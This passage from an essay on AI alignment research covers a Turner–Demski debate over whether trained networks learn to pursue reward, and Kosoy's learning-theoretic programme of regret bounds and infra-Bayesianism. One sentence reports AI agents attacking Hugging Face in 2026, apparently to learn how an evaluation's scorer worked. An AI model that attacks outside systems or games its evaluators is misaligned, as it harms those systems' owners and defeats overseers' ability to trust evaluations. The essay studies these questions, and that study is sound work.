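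They also differed over what happens if a network learns both goals. Turner thought that this could be acceptable, since an agent can value several things and each value will influence its plans. Demski worried that one value would take over. Suppose an agent is 51% sure that it should value diamonds and 49% sure that it should value reward. One plan is worth 2 by the first standard and 1 by the second, and another plan is worth 1 and 2. The expected values are

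$$0.51\times2+0.49\times1=1.51\qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.51\times1+0.49\times2=1.49,$$

so an agent that maximises expected value will always choose the diamond plan, and a small change in its beliefs would make it always choose the other. An agent that bargained between the two values would flip a coin. Demski saw no reason to expect networks to bargain by default, while Turner expected them to, because several learned motives would influence each choice.

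Turner also thought that Demski's argument proved too much. It would apply to any training signal, since some part of the network might learn to pursue only the signal, and then no signal would be safe. Demski thought developers would probably need training signals that depend on what happens inside the network and not just on its outputs. ARC wants its estimates to provide signals of this kind.

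Turner's experiment is worth doing in any case. If the network pursued the reward, his conjecture would fail for at least one kind of network. If it didn't, the breaker would have to explain what changes as networks grow. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026, apparently to understand how an evaluation's scorer worked, show that some trained systems do attend to whatever is judging them. But Turner never denied that this could happen eventually, and the incident doesn't show when in training the tendency arose.

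### A theory that ends in an algorithm

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician and former research associate of MIRI, has tried since 2018 to avoid choosing between concepts and strategies. Her learning-theoretic programme aims to define agents and alignment mathematically, and then to produce an algorithm with a proof that it behaves well. The agent would have to learn and act, as AIXI does, but unlike AIXI it would have to be something a computer could run. Logical inductors also learn, and a computer can in principle run them, but they don't choose actions.

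The proofs she looks for are usually bounds on regret, meaning how much worse an agent does than one that knew the best policy all along. If $V^*$ is the best average reward per step and $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, the regret after $T$ steps is

$$R(T)=T\,V^*-\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\Big].$$

If $R(T)$ grows only as fast as $\sqrt T$, the average loss per step shrinks towards zero. After 10,000 steps, it would be about a hundredth of what it was after the first step.

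Standard bounds of this kind usually assume that no mistake is permanent. If one of two buttons destroys everything and the agent can't tell which, it can't safely find out by trying them. In a 2019 paper, Kosoy let the agent hand some decisions to an adviser who knows how to avoid such traps, and proved a regret bound for an algorithm that decides when to ask. The result addresses irreversible events, which the theorem about world models leaves out. But the proof covers only finitely many states, actions and possible environments, and it requires an adviser who never makes a fatal mistake. For a powerful AI, that adviser would probably have to be a person, who might not recognise the trap.

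Kosoy and Alexander Appel have also worked on the problem that the true world is too big to be among an agent's hypotheses. In their theory, infra-Bayesianism, a hypothesis can be incomplete, giving a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. The agent judges each policy by its worst expected result within the set.

Suppose a bookkeeper knows only that an invoice has between a 10% and a 40% chance of being fake. Paying it is worth 10 if it is genuine and −20 if it is fake, while checking it first is worth 6 either way. At a 10% chance of a fake, paying is worth 7 on average, but at 40% it is worth −2. The bookkeeper therefore checks, which guarantees 6 without having to learn what determines the chance of a fake.

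Learning is harder when the hypotheses are incomplete, because the world may behave differently each time and still fit the same hypothesis. In 2024 Kosoy published an algorithm for a simple version, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options whose results it can only partly describe, and proved a bound on the algorithm's regret for certain classes of hypotheses. She and Appel later proved bounds for a wider range of decisions. These results combine a concept with an algorithm and a proof, as the programme intends.

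The algorithms are still far from competitive with trained networks. The bounds don't apply to networks trained by gradient descent, and in rich environments the computations may be far too slow. The bounds also measure success by a reward that someone has already specified, which leaves open how to specify what people want. Kosoy has sketched a scheme in which an AI would identify its user as an agent, infer the user's goals and help achieve them, but no one has proved that a practical algorithm could do this safely.

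Demski told Turner that Kosoy had some interesting ideas about AIs that develop goals of their own during training. But as far as Demski understood them, these ideas would not stop a network from modelling its own training process, so a breaker could still raise the counterexample that he and Turner had been arguing about.
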